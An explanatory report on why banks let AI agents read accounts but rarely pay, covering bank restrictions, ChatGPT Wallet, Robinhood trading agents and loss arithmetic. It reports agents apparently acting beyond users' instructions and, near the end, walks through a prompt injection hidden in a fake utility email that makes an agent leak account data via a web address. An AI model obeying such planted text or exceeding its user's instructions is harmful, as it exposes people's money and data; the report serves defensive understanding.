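# Giving AI agents wallets and payment authority: why trust lags behind read-only access

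## What an agent can do with read access and with payment authority

An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses and carries out steps toward a goal, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a connection to a bank. As people hand household and business errands to agents, banks and card companies have to decide how much of a customer's money an agent may reach. Read access lets an agent see balances, transactions or prices without changing anything. Payment authority lets it start or sign a transaction that moves money or other assets. Agents commonly have read access but rarely have payment authority. *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), from the trade publication PYMNTS, reports that four large US financial firms said within a week in October 2026 that outside agents could not move customers'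 money, though approved connections could still read balances. Much of the argument over that difference is about how the agent gets into the account and whether anyone can reverse a payment.

### One electricity bill

Suppose a household tells its agent to deal with the electricity bill. With read access, the agent opens the utility's email and finds that the household owes $142.60 by the 18th. It sees that the bank account holds $2,400 and that rent of $1,150 goes out on the 17th, and reports that there is enough for both. None of this changes the account. If the agent misreads the bill as $1,426, the wrong figure alarms the household, but the household can check the bill itself.

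With payment authority, the agent also fills in a payee, an amount, a date and a customer reference, then submits the payment. If it makes the same decimal point error, it now sends $1,426 to the utility and leaves too little for the rent. It also needs the payee's details, which it didn't need for reading, and can get those wrong too.

An agent can also prepare a payment for a person to send. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a review of 317 works, treats this kind of preparation as a separate pattern, between read-only analysis and arrangements in which the agent executes or signs transactions. The review also compares an ordinary data request, such as a weather lookup, with a blockchain payment. Software can repeat the lookup without changing anything, and a mistake does little harm, whereas the payment permanently transfers ownership and a mistake can lose the whole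 sum.

A bank account lies somewhere between those two extremes. A balance is more sensitive than a weather report, and it can't be made private again once it leaks. A card payment is also much easier to reverse than a blockchain transfer. The contrast between read access and payment authority still holds, but it is weaker for a household paying a bill than for a cryptocurrency trader.

### Three ways into the money

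The narrowest form of access is a data connection, in which the customer authorises a particular company to collect records through a separate interface that the bank runs for software. Banks already grant this kind of access to budgeting programs such as Quicken, according to *Scoop*, an Axios report on agents inside US bank accounts (Mills, 2026). An agent using such a connection can check the household's balance and find last month's payment to the utility, but it cannot use the connection to send the next one.

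In the United States, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2024) required banks to share a customer's data, on request, with third parties the customer has authorised. The CFPB's *§ 1033.311 Requirements applicable to developer interface* forbids banks to let third parties in with the customer's own login or to set unreasonable limits on how often they may request data. Under the CFPB's *§ 1033.321 Interface access*, a bank may still refuse a third party on reasonable security or risk-management grounds. Mondaq's *CFPB Finalizes Personal Financial Data Rights Rule* explains that customers get an easy way to revoke access. These terms may change, as PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Spotlights Data-Access Fees* (2026) reported in August that the bureau was moving ahead with a rewrite that would let banks charge for access.

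Through a connection of this kind, the bank knows which company is asking for data, which records it requests and how often. The bank can block one company without locking out the customer, but it cannot see what the agent does with the data afterwards. The 2024 rule legally limits companies to the purposes the customer asked for, but no technical barrier enforces that limit. Reading and paying are also not fully separate, because some data can be used to make payments. In the US, a company that has an account number and a routing number has most of what it needs to pull money out of the account by direct debit.

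A second way to give an agent access is credential sharing, in which the customer gives the agent a username and password and the agent logs in as the customer would. Long before AI agents, companies used customers' passwords to copy data from online banking pages. The CFPB called this method, known as screen scraping, common but risky because the software takes data indiscriminately. National Mortgage News' *What the CFPB's open banking rule will do to data privacy, security* reported the bureau's further warning that a company that stores passwords when a safer connection exists may be "needlessly exposing consumers to harm".

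An agent with a customer's login can do whatever the customer can do online. A household that shares its login only to have its balance checked also gives the agent the power to make payments, add new payees and perhaps change the contact details on the account. The bank can look for clues to who is logged in, such as an unfamiliar device or inhumanly fast clicking, and it can ask for a one-time code before sending a payment. But one bank executive told Mills that the bank struggles to tell agents apart, or to know whether the customer authorised an agent at all. Most banks' guidelines require people to log in to their own accounts, so using an agent breaks them even when the customer has agreed.

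Mills relied largely on unnamed sources, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said that the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. The report is therefore weak evidence of how often agents do something the customer never asked for. It is easier to believe that banks have difficulty identifying agents, because a bank checks for the correct password and the agent has it.

The agent can also have a wallet of its own. An everyday wallet holds cash and cards, while a cryptocurrency wallet is a set of cryptographic keys. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents that trade and pay, uses "digital wallet" for blockchain wallets, stored-value accounts and payment credentials that someone has delegated to the agent. In this report, a wallet similarly means any account, stored card or set of keys from which an agent can pay.

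For the electricity bill, the agent's wallet would most likely be a payment token, a substitute card number that the card network or issuing bank links to the household's real card. The token can be restricted to one agent, one merchant or one purchase. The agent gives it to the utility, the network matches it to the card, and the issuer approves or declines the charge. If the issuer created the token for the agent, it can tell which payments the agent made. It can also decline charges that fall outside the token's terms, and cancel the token without cancelling the household's card. A prepaid account is a cruder control that stops the agent from spending more than the household has put in.

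A cryptocurrency wallet works differently because no bank backs it. A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that owning a bitcoin simply means being the recipient in a correctly signed message on Bitcoin's ledger. To pass the coin on, the owner writes a new message and signs it with a private key, a long secret number. The signature is a proof that other computers can check without learning the key. If it is valid and the owner has not already spent the coin, the network records the payment.

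That check does not show who or what used the key. On most public blockchains, anyone can see the amount and the two addresses, but not a customer's name or whether a person or software signed. Algithami describes the key as a bearer asset, somewhat like cash, because whoever holds it controls the assets. A bank can cut off a company's data connection, but nobody can revoke a private key that an agent has copied, so the owner has to move the assets to a new address before someone else does. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, the language model either controls the private keys directly or has delegated power to sign, according to Mao and colleagues. The owner then has to build any restrictions into the wallet, such as a spending limit enforced by software outside the model or an allowlist of permitted payees.

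### Taking a payment back

The agent might pay the wrong party because it mistyped an account number or landed on a website that imitates the utility's. What the household can do then depends heavily on how the agent paid.

Card payments are the easiest to reverse. The issuer approves the charge at once, but the money usually reaches the merchant's bank later, and the merchant can cancel or refund the charge. If the merchant refuses, the household can dispute the charge with its card issuer before a deadline, often about 120 days. An issuer that accepts the dispute takes the money back through the card network, which is called a chargeback, and the merchant can contest it with evidence. Card networks wrote their dispute categories for complaints like a stolen card or goods that never arrived, so a purchase that an authorised agent made by misunderstanding its user does not fit them neatly.

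How easily a bank transfer can be reversed depends a lot on who starts it. When a utility collects money by direct debit, the customer's bank can normally return a debit the customer never authorised, if the customer reports it in time. When an agent sends money from the account, the bank has carried out what looks like its customer's instruction. Recovering the money then usually means asking the receiving bank for help, and the recipient may have to agree. The main US system for batch transfers allows reversals within five banking days for a few plain errors, such as a duplicate payment or a wrong amount. Wires and instant transfers are generally final once the receiving bank has accepted them. A bank may sometimes have to compensate a customer for a transfer it cannot retrieve, but this shifts the loss to the bank without reversing the payment.

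Allen and colleagues observe that in conventional systems an operator can suspend a misbehaving agent or reverse a fraudulent transaction, while on a blockchain no such party exists and transfers are final by design. If the agent sends money to a stranger's address, the household can recover it only if the stranger sends it back, and money sent to an address that nobody controls is lost.

Stablecoins, tokens that track the value of a currency such as the dollar, reduce this problem a little. Agents that pay over newer web payment protocols use them far more than bitcoin or other volatile coins. Circle and Tether, which issue the two best-known dollar stablecoins, can freeze tokens and do so at the request of sanctions authorities. A freeze stops the holder from spending the tokens but does not in itself return them to anyone. A household with a misdirected bill payment also has no sanctions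 authority to request a freeze on its behalf.

Who receives a payment can matter as much as how it is sent. If the agent sends $1,426 to the real utility, the household has a large credit on its electricity account and can ask for a refund, whatever the payment method. When the recipient is a thief or cannot be found, the method determines whether the household can recover the money.

### How much the agent decides alone

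Payment authority also comes in degrees. Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels of autonomy in financial work, and the household's agent could operate at any of them.

| Level | As Mao and colleagues define it | The electricity bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0, advisory | The agent analyses and recommends; people take every action | The agent reports the amount and the due date, and the household pays |
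| 1, supervised | The agent proposes transactions and carries out pre-approved types within strict limits; people approve exceptions | The agent pays the usual utility up to $200 a month, and asks about a bill for $310 |
| 2, delegated | The agent carries out a broad range of transactions within a policy; people review periodically | The agent pays all the household's bills, choosing the date and the account, and the household reads through the list each month |
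| 3, fully autonomous | The agent runs the whole operation; people set only high-level goals and constraints | Told to keep the power on cheaply, the agent changes supplier, draws on savings for the winter bills and pays them |

Only the advisory agent can work with read access alone. From the supervised level upwards, the household gives the agent some standing permission, which the agent can then use without asking again. Mao and colleagues focus on delegated and fully autonomous agents because, they say, these bring new kinds of risk that supervised agents do not.

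Per-purchase approval, a very common design in which the agent prepares each payment and a person confirms it, fits the scale awkwardly. Mao and colleagues call tools that need this confirmation "co-pilot systems" and exclude them from their definition of an autonomous financial agent. The nearest match on their scale is a supervised agent with an empty list of pre-approved payments, so every bill is an exception.

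The levels describe what the household has told the agent to do, which may be much less than what the agent is able to do. If the supervised agent with the $200 ceiling pays by logging in with the household's password, the ceiling exists only in its instructions. If it then misreads a bill or falls for a prompt injection (text that someone has planted in an email or web page to make an agent follow their orders), the bank may well carry out a $2,000 transfer, because the login allows it. If the same agent pays with a token that works only at that utility and only up to $200, the issuer will decline the larger payment.

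## How far payment authority lags behind read access

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that can shop and run other errands on websites. *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026) describes another agent, Instinct, which automatically booked an Uber to fit its user's flight. Agents like these can operate a bank's website if a customer gives them the password. By late October JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America, Charles Schwab and Morgan Stanley had all restricted outside agents, meaning agents that the firm neither runs nor has approved. Mills reported that most large banks nevertheless let approved software read a customer's accounts, or are moving that way.

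### Where each firm draws the line

The firms described their policies in earnings calls, interviews and statements to reporters, some more precisely than others. The table combines details from Cohen, PYMNTS and Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026).

| Firm | What it blocks | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Outside agents acting for retail customers | Reading balances through authorised connections |
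| Citigroup | Outside agents logging in or making transactions on its digital banking platforms | Limited, read-only access through certain data-sharing providers |
| Bank of America | Outside agents moving customers' money | Reading balances through authorised connections |
| Charles Schwab | Outside agents logging in as a client, and any connected model moving money | Reading, and some trading, through connections that Schwab controls |

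Unnamed sources told Mills that Morgan Stanley has also begun blocking outside agents from its platforms, but they did not say what the bank still lets software read.

An agent can get a Citigroup customer's balance without logging in, through a data-sharing provider the customer has authorised, but it cannot pay a bill that way. JPMorgan will not let outside agents operate in its systems until the tools it is building to protect customers are ready. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced the policy on October 13 and named Muse and Instinct as examples of agents the bank would keep out.

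Bank of America gave its reasons a day later. It wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and it wants rules on who is liable when an agent pays. Albu adds that the bank is working with agent developers so that customers can trace money an agent has moved. Later in October, the bank emailed customers to ask them not to share usernames or passwords with AI assistants (Keverenge, 2026, *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*).

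Schwab allows somewhat more than reading. On October 15 it described a pilot in which traders connect one AI model to its systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI programs to tools and data. Schwab handles the login itself and does not let the model move money in client accounts, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026). But its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the same day that some clients already trade through language models and that their number was growing.

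A bad trade can lose a client a lot of money, but the shares it buys stay in the client's account, whereas a transfer can send cash to a stranger. A firm that worries mostly about theft can reasonably allow trades and forbid transfers. Wurster also considers it too risky to let AI make financial decisions without a person's approval, according to InternetUA's *Необхідні обмеження* (2026), a Ukrainian report drawing on a Gizmodo article. Trading through a language model at Schwab may therefore mean that the model prepares an order and the client approves it.

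Schwab is stricter with Claude for Financial Advisors, a version of Anthropic's Claude for professional advisers, which it limits to read-only access. Advisers know more about finance than most retail customers, so doubt about customers' judgment does not seem to be Schwab's only reason for restricting agents.

The banks do not present these policies as permanent. Schwab plans to add more clients and models to its pilot in the coming months, and several executives told Mills that banks would have to find a middle ground because customers will want to use agents. Albu reports that regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions. Banks would lose cheap deposits if agents moved idle cash into higher-interest accounts, so safety is probably not their only motive.

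### Reports of agents acting on their own

The most alarming evidence for the restrictions came on October 22, when Mills reported that agents inside customers' accounts had tried to do things their users apparently had not asked for. Most cases in that report are less dramatic and involve credential sharing with the customer's consent. In others, banks tracked agents that phoned call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

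The anonymous sources did not tie the independent behaviour to a particular bank. The report does not count these cases, describe a specific transaction or record a loss. The observation itself is also uncertain, because many banks cannot tell which actions the user asked for. If a customer tells an agent to sort out a disputed fee and the agent decides to phone the bank, the bank receives a strange call but never sees the instruction behind it, so it may not be able to tell whether the agent is following a vague request or has gone beyond it.

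Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) appeared the next day and cited two people familiar with the situation who confirmed that major banks were blocking outside agents. It relied on the Axios story for the claim that agents had exceeded their instructions, so it supports that claim much less well than it supports the existence of the blocks. A person in the industry added that banks typically flag and stop transactions by agents using shared passwords, though a bank cannot treat such a transaction as unauthorised if the customer supplied the password.

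Executives also use "rogue" loosely. When Wurster spoke to financial advisers about "rogue agents" on October 28, he meant agents that log in on a client's behalf, which the client may well have asked them to do. Other people use the word for an agent that disobeys its user or gets into an account without the customer's permission. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. That does not contradict the Axios report, since the sources did not say the incidents happened there, but it means that one of the firms blocking agents was not responding to misbehaviour it had seen on its own platforms.

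Schwab is the only one of the five to give figures for how often it stops agents, and the figures vary with the occasion:

- On October 15 Wurster told investors that he received a daily report of blocked agents and that the number was "not many".
- In a television interview that InternetUA reported on October 19, he put it at dozens of attempts a week, with the total not yet in the hundreds.
- On October 28 he told advisers that Schwab might see "a particular AI agent" try to log in 30, 40 or 50 times a week.

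These accounts may all be true. PYMNTS reported that Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week, so Muse alone may make up much of the total. But if several agents each tried 50 times a week, the total would pass 100, which is harder to reconcile with the television interview. Even a few hundred attempts would be very few for a firm that holds $13.33 trillion of client assets.

The count includes only agents that Schwab recognised, so it misses any that passed for human customers. It could also count one agent many times if that agent kept retrying a failed login. The figure therefore does not show how many clients have tried to use agents. It also does not show that any of these agents tried to take money, because an agent has to log in even to check a balance.

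### ChatGPT could read accounts six months before it could pay

OpenAI introduced read access and payment authority at different times. In May 2026 it began letting ChatGPT users in the United States connect their financial accounts. They connect through Plaid, which links bank accounts to other software. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) lists support for more than 12,000 financial institutions. After the user signs in once, ChatGPT shows a dashboard of spending, investments and upcoming payments and uses the data to answer questions.

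Once connected, ChatGPT can see balances, transactions, investments and debts. It cannot change anything in the accounts or see full account numbers. Collecting money by direct debit is harder without those numbers, so the connection is much safer than sharing a password.

Users who worry about privacy have reason to hesitate before connecting a financial account to ChatGPT, even though the connection cannot move money. If a user disconnects an account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but financial details in past conversations remain until the user deletes those conversations. ChatGPT can also save facts about the user's money, such as a debt to a parent, as "financial memories" for later use.

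ChatGPT Wallet followed on November 13. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as a way for agents to pay without access to the user's card details. It is initially available through dots, OpenAI's personal agents. Users must be at least 18, live in the United States, subscribe to the Pro plan, and have an eligible US-issued Visa, Mastercard or American Express card.

Suppose a user asks a dot to buy a $60 kettle. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, and Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, describe the steps:

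1. The user adds a card to the wallet. This happens only once.
2. The dot finds the kettle and prepares the purchase.
3. The user reviews the item, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check.
4. The wallet creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.
5. The card network issues a payment token with its own card number, security code and expiry date.
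6. The shop charges the token, and the $60 appears on the user's ordinary card.

Neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card number. The user keeps the card's rewards and its protections for eligible disputes, such as a kettle that arrives broken. The network issues the token only after the user approves, so the agent can't pay for the wrong kettle before the user has had a chance to notice the mistake. How much the token limits the agent after approval depends on whether it works only for that shop and amount.

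Under this design, the agent does nearly everything except decide to spend. It can complete a payment, so it has payment authority in a narrow sense, but it has no standing permission. In Mao and colleagues' scheme from the previous section, this is a co-pilot system. The household with the electricity bill would still have to confirm the payment every month.

The wallet also avoids the banks' restrictions without breaking them, because it charges a card and the agent never logs in to the bank. A customer whose bank blocks agents at login may therefore still be able to use one to buy things with that bank's card. The agent cannot use the wallet to send bank transfers or move savings, which the banks seem most anxious to prevent.

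OpenAI does not intend to keep the check on every purchase forever. It expects users eventually to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent by setting clear parameters", according to its announcement, quoted in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). A user might approve in advance all purchases within a spending limit, a category of goods or a period of time. OpenAI promises stronger safeguards for this, including biometric checks and clear records of what the user authorised. The statement Steele quotes has no date for the change, and it is not evidence that the safeguards will work.

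A user's approval may not be enough to complete a purchase. OpenAI warns that some websites may block agents by accident and that fraud systems may decline legitimate purchases. It published guidance asking shops to recognise Web Bot Auth, which lets bots sign their requests so that websites can check which bot sent them. Other businesses block agents on purpose. Amazon moved to stop Muse from shopping on its site, and United Airlines announced two days before the wallet's launch that it would restrict agents, including those coming through travel agencies.

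OpenAI took six weeks to extend account reading from Pro subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan. Three weeks after the wallet's launch, it is too early to tell whether payments will spread more slowly. But OpenAI set stricter conditions for paying than for reading from the start, requiring users to authorise every purchase but the data connection only once.

### Agents that already trade without asking

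Robinhood, a US retail brokerage, has gone much further. In May 2026 it began letting customers connect outside agents that could trade shares and make credit card purchases. Cohen reports that Robinhood did not require the customer to approve each transaction. Customers could therefore give agents standing permission to make payments, as well as trades, six months before OpenAI released a wallet that did not allow this.

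In late September Robinhood offered all of its roughly 29 million customers agents that need no technical knowledge to use. The customer names the agent, picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and types an instruction such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock". Robinhood also described a feature called Loops, which repeats a strategy under conditions the customer sets. A Loop might check the market every morning and buy when a price falls far enough, or run overnight.

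These agents trade from a separate account that the customer funds, so they cannot reach the rest of the customer's money at Robinhood. The customer can also limit how much the agent trades at a time.

Reports disagree about whether customers have to confirm each trade. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes confirmation as something customers can opt into. PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) reports that customers approve each order by default and would soon be able to let an agent trade on its own. *睡着觉也能炒股？* (卜), a Chinese report on the launch, also describes approval as the default. The last two accounts agree and are more specific about the setting, so they are probably right about the new agents. Cohen was describing the connection for outside agents, which may have different settings. In all three accounts,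 customers can choose to let an agent trade without asking.

By late September, more than 150,000 Robinhood customers had opened accounts for agents, and agents were transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. If those accounts produced all the activity, each averaged about 200 transactions a day, or one every seven minutes around the clock, which is more than almost anyone would approve by hand.

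The 30 million actions a day may not all be unapproved trades, because the Chinese report uses a broader word, closer to "operations", which could include looking up a price or checking a balance. If most were lookups, the figure mainly shows heavy use of read access. Robinhood supplied the numbers and wants to attract active traders. Neither report separates completed trades from other activity or gives the amount of money involved. The 150,000 accounts are a better guide to adoption. They amount to about one customer in 200, before Robinhood opened the simpler agents to everyone else.

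Roberts notes that, like Robinhood, the brokerages eToro and Public and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase let customers connect their own agents. An agent that controls its own cryptocurrency keys does not need permission from a bank or any other company. The restrictions described here come from American firms. In China, Alibaba has linked its Qwen assistant to Alipay, one of the country's main payment apps, so that people can order and pay within a conversation. Such a purchase is a counterexample to the gap between read access and payment authority only if the customer does not have to confirm it.

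### What customers seem to want

Consumers want agents to ask them before buying anything, according to research by PYMNTS. In the same research, 37% of the people PYMNTS calls "AI power users" already use AI as their main tool for "managing finances and banking".

The 37% figure comes from power users, who are a poor guide to how much the average bank customer supports financial agents. "Managing finances" is also a vague phrase, and someone who asks a chatbot to draw up a budget could fairly say yes to it without ever giving AI access to an account.

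PYMNTS writes for the payments industry, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Wanting to be asked first is also ambiguous, since it could mean confirming every purchase or approving a month's groceries in advance. ChatGPT Wallet currently offers only confirmation of each purchase.

Usage figures are a useful check on surveys, although they too come from the companies involved. OpenAI says more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgeting, investments and similar matters. By contrast, Robinhood had at most hundreds of thousands of agent accounts when it released its figures. Wurster takes the small number of blocked logins at Schwab as a sign that few clients want to hand their finances over to agents.

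He may be right, but the number of attempts is a poor measure of demand when the firm blocks them. A client whose agent twice fails to log in will probably give up, and one who has read about the policy may never try. Robinhood invites its customers to use agents and gives them a separate account to try them with. Those customers also chose a brokerage that caters to active traders. The two firms' figures could differ because of their customers' tastes or because of the firms' own rules, and we can't tell which from usage figures alone.

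## The case for letting agents read but not pay

When Jamie Dimon announced JPMorgan's restrictions on October 13, he said that letting in "just any outside agent" would be "too risky for clients and for JPMorgan" (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*). He added that there could be thousands of rogue agents, and that customers who let one into their account are responsible for that decision (财联社, 2026, *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任*).

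JPMorgan objects to agents that use a customer's login, but still supports authorised data sharing. Schwab's Rick Wurster has a similar concern. According to 财联社, he worries less about AI itself than about outside agents that use clients' credentials and operate outside Schwab's control.

People may hold this position more because they worry about an agent getting out of control than because they doubt it can pay bills. Hong discusses Dimon's remarks alongside recent incidents in which AI agents got into systems without permission, including a public Medicare statistics service. None of those systems was a bank account, but the incidents make the fear of a rogue agent more realistic than it would have been a year earlier.

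### Customer, agent or thief

Two industry leaders told a banking conference in June that banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software that acts as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). The table shows why this is hard to fix when everyone uses the same login page.

| Who is logging in | Password | Other clues | What the bank should do |
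|---|---|---|---|
| The customer | Correct | Familiar phone, human pace | Carry out the payment |
| An agent the customer sent | Correct | Often an unfamiliar server, machine pace | Depends on what the customer asked for |
| A thief, or a thief's agent | Correct, if stolen | Often an unfamiliar server, machine pace | Refuse |

To a bank, an authorised agent looks a lot like a thief, because both may log in quickly from unfamiliar servers. The bank can't tighten its checks on such logins without blocking agents as well as thieves, and relaxing the checks helps both. An agent that runs in the customer's own browser looks like the customer instead. One-time codes help only a little. A customer who gives an agent the code shows that they agreed to the login, but the bank still doesn't know whether they wanted the $1,426 payment that follows.

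This problem follows from the way passwords work, so it would exist even if the Axios reports of agents exceeding their instructions were wrong. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) says Reuters could not immediately verify those reports.

A bank that cannot tell who has logged in has a reason to keep agents off its login page altogether, even for checking a balance. It has much less reason to refuse an agent that connects by a separate route and identifies itself, whether to read data or make a payment. Data connections already work this way for reading, and a payment token issued to one agent can do the same for paying. Meta and the customer service company Sierra are developing a standard for any kind of task, called Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy". Under it, an agent would identify itself to a company and obtain the customer's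 permission, whether it was buying a sweater or applying for a mortgage.

Even if such a standard works perfectly and the bank always knows which agent it is dealing with, the agent may still pay the wrong amount or the wrong party. To justify letting agents read but not pay, the cautious side needs an argument about the size of the loss.

### What a wrong payment costs on average

A simple formula captures that argument:

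*expected loss per action = chance of a wrong payment × amount within reach × share not recovered*

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent makes a wrong payment once in every 1,000 attempts. If each wrong payment empties a $20,000 account and none of the money can be recovered, the expected loss is 0.001 × $20,000, or $20 per payment. Few people would accept that to avoid paying an electricity bill by hand. An agent with only read access can't move any money, so the expected loss from wrong payments is zero.

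If the same agent has a $100 limit and a payment method that recovers 80% of wrong payments, the expected loss is 0.001 × $100 × 0.2, or $0.02.

The second arrangement costs a thousandth as much, although the agent is no better at its job. The limit cuts the cost by a factor of 200, and the recovery cuts it by another factor of five. With the whole account still exposed, the developer would have to reduce the agent's error rate from one in 1,000 to one in a million to get the same result.

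If confirming a payment takes a minute and the customer values an hour at $15, an agent that pays without asking saves the customer $0.25 worth of time. With the full account exposed, that saving exceeds the expected loss only if the agent errs less than once in 80,000 payments, compared with once in 80 under the $100 limit and 80% recovery.

The $20 figure depends heavily on the assumption that a wrong payment takes all the money the agent can reach. That is reasonable if a thief controls the agent, but too pessimistic for an ordinary mistake. An agent that pays $1,426 on a $142.60 bill overpays by $1,283.40. If every error were that size, the expected loss would be about $1.28 per payment, even if the utility refunded nothing.

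The $0.02 figure is also correct only if the $100 limit applies to total spending. If it applies to each payment separately, an agent that goes wrong can make 200 payments of $100 and empty the account.

The amount recovered also depends on whether it is measured for the bank or for the customer. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reports that major US banks are warning customers that they could be held responsible for their agents' mistakes. For a customer who recovers nothing, the expected loss under the $100 limit rises to $0.10. This is still small, so the case for a low limit doesn't depend on generous refunds.

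An average can also hide the outcome people fear most. A household that lets the agent make ten payments a month, at an error rate of one in 1,000, has about an 11% chance of at least one wrong payment in a year. Most households can accept that chance if the mistake would lose them $100, but they would probably refuse even a much smaller chance of losing their savings.

Banks also have to worry that many customers may use agents built on the same model. If a million customers each make one payment under the first set of assumptions, the bank can expect about 1,000 wrong payments and $20 million of losses. But software errors are often shared, so a faulty update could make every agent fail on the same morning. In the worst case, the million customers would lose $20 billion. Mills reports that banks are already planning for the "day after" such a failure, so that they can quickly secure accounts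 or restore customers' access.

Cryptocurrency adds a cost that the formula leaves out. On many blockchains, anyone can see a transaction before the network records it. Algithami describes how other traders profit by placing orders just before or after a pending trade, so that the original trader gets a worse price. An agent can therefore lose money this way even on a trade its owner wanted, a risk it doesn't face when it only looks up a price.

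### Rules older than AI agents

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, set out the principle of least privilege. Every program and user should have only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", to limit the damage from an accident or a break-in. A budgeting agent needs to see balances and past transactions but does not need to send money, so under this principle it should not be able to.

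Least privilege supports read-only access only for agents whose job is reading, though people sometimes cite it as a reason to limit all agents to reading. An agent hired to pay the electricity bill needs to send money. In that case, least privilege favours letting the agent pay that one utility up to a modest sum, and it rules out giving the agent the household's password, which would give it access to everything.

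Separation of duties is an accounting rule. A company that buys parts might have one employee place the order, another confirm that the parts arrived, and a third approve the payment after comparing the order, the delivery record and the invoice. An employee who invents a supplier then needs a colleague's help to get it paid, and an honest mistake has to get past several people.

David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, built a theory of computer security on practices like this one. Their paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), argued that researchers had concentrated too much on the military's main concern, keeping secrets from people without clearance. Businesses also have secrets, but Clark and Wilson thought a commercial system depends above all on preventing improper changes to its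 records, whether through fraud or error. A company is harmed if a rival reads its accounts but can carry on, whereas a company that can no longer trust its own accounts doesn't know what it owns or owes.

They proposed that users should change important records only through a small set of programs that an expert has checked, each of which takes the records from one valid state to another. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a program that takes $500 from cash must add a matching entry elsewhere so the books still balance. The system also keeps a list of which user may run which program on which records, and writes a log from which an auditor can reconstruct what happened. Whoever certifies a program must not be allowed to run it.

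One of their rules, which is especially relevant to AI agents, requires a program that takes in outside data, such as keyboard input, to either turn it into a valid entry or reject it. An agent that reads an emailed invoice and pays it converts untrusted text into a change in the accounts. An expert can inspect an ordinary payment program and establish what it will do with a malformed invoice, but a language model is much harder to certify because, as Algithami points out, it can produce different outputs from identical inputs.

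This is a good argument against letting the model alter accounts directly, but a weaker one against letting it request payments. In Clark and Wilson's scheme, the agent could be an untrusted user that requests payments through a checked program, and the program could refuse any request above $200 or to an unknown payee. The German bank Scalable Capital has a version of this. Since August, assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have been able to analyse a customer's portfolio and place trades, but the customer must approve each trade, and the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money. Multi-party signing is a rough equivalent for cryptocurrency, since no single party holds enough of the key to move the assets.

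The accounting rules suit households less well than they suit companies. A person who pays the household bills already finds the invoice, judges it and sends the money, with nobody to check. Handing the whole job to an agent therefore removes no separation of duties. Having the agent do the rest while the person controls the final payment would create one, provided the person really checks. Using a second AI agent as the checker may help less than expected, since two agents built on the same model could both accept the same fake invoice.

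### Reading can do harm too

Clark and Wilson wrote about companies' records when few people could be robbed through a home computer. Today a stranger who learns a household's balance, its landlord's name and the date its rent goes out can write a convincing message claiming that the landlord's bank details have changed. The household can't replace a leaked transaction history the way it can replace a password or card.

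In 2025, criminals bribed overseas support staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to copy the records of about 69,000 customers, including names, addresses, images of identity documents, balances and transaction histories. The staff handed over no passwords or private keys and could not move customers' funds. The criminals wanted the records so they could pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to send them cryptocurrency.

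Coinbase promised to reimburse customers who had fallen for this, and estimated that repayments and repairs would cost $180 million to $400 million in total. That is roughly $2,600 to $5,800 for each customer in the stolen records, though the average customer lost less than that to fraud because some of the money was for repairs. The theft shows that people who can only look at accounts can set off large losses, although no AI agent took the data in this case.

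Stolen card records can have similar effects. Hong describes a research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, on a criminal campaign in which three AI agents allegedly broke into at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records from two of them. The agents belonged to the attackers, so the case is evidence that criminals are interested in payment data, but it is little evidence about the risk of connecting one's own assistant to a bank. Banks have also warned that shopping agents could expose card details (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*).

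A customer's own agent can leak data if someone tricks it. Simon Willison, a British programmer, described the conditions in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). The agent must have access to private data, it must read text that a stranger could have written, and it must have some way to send information out. An assistant connected to both a bank account and an email inbox easily meets all of them. In the case of the household's agent, a leak might happen like this:

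1. A criminal sends the household an email that looks like a notice from the electricity company. It contains a prompt injection, perhaps in white text on a white background.
2. The household asks the agent whether it can afford this month's bill.
3. The agent searches the inbox for the bill and reads the criminal's email along with the real one.
4. Following the hidden instructions, it looks up the balance and recent payments, and adds them to the end of a web address.
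5. The agent opens the address, and the criminal's server records everything in it.

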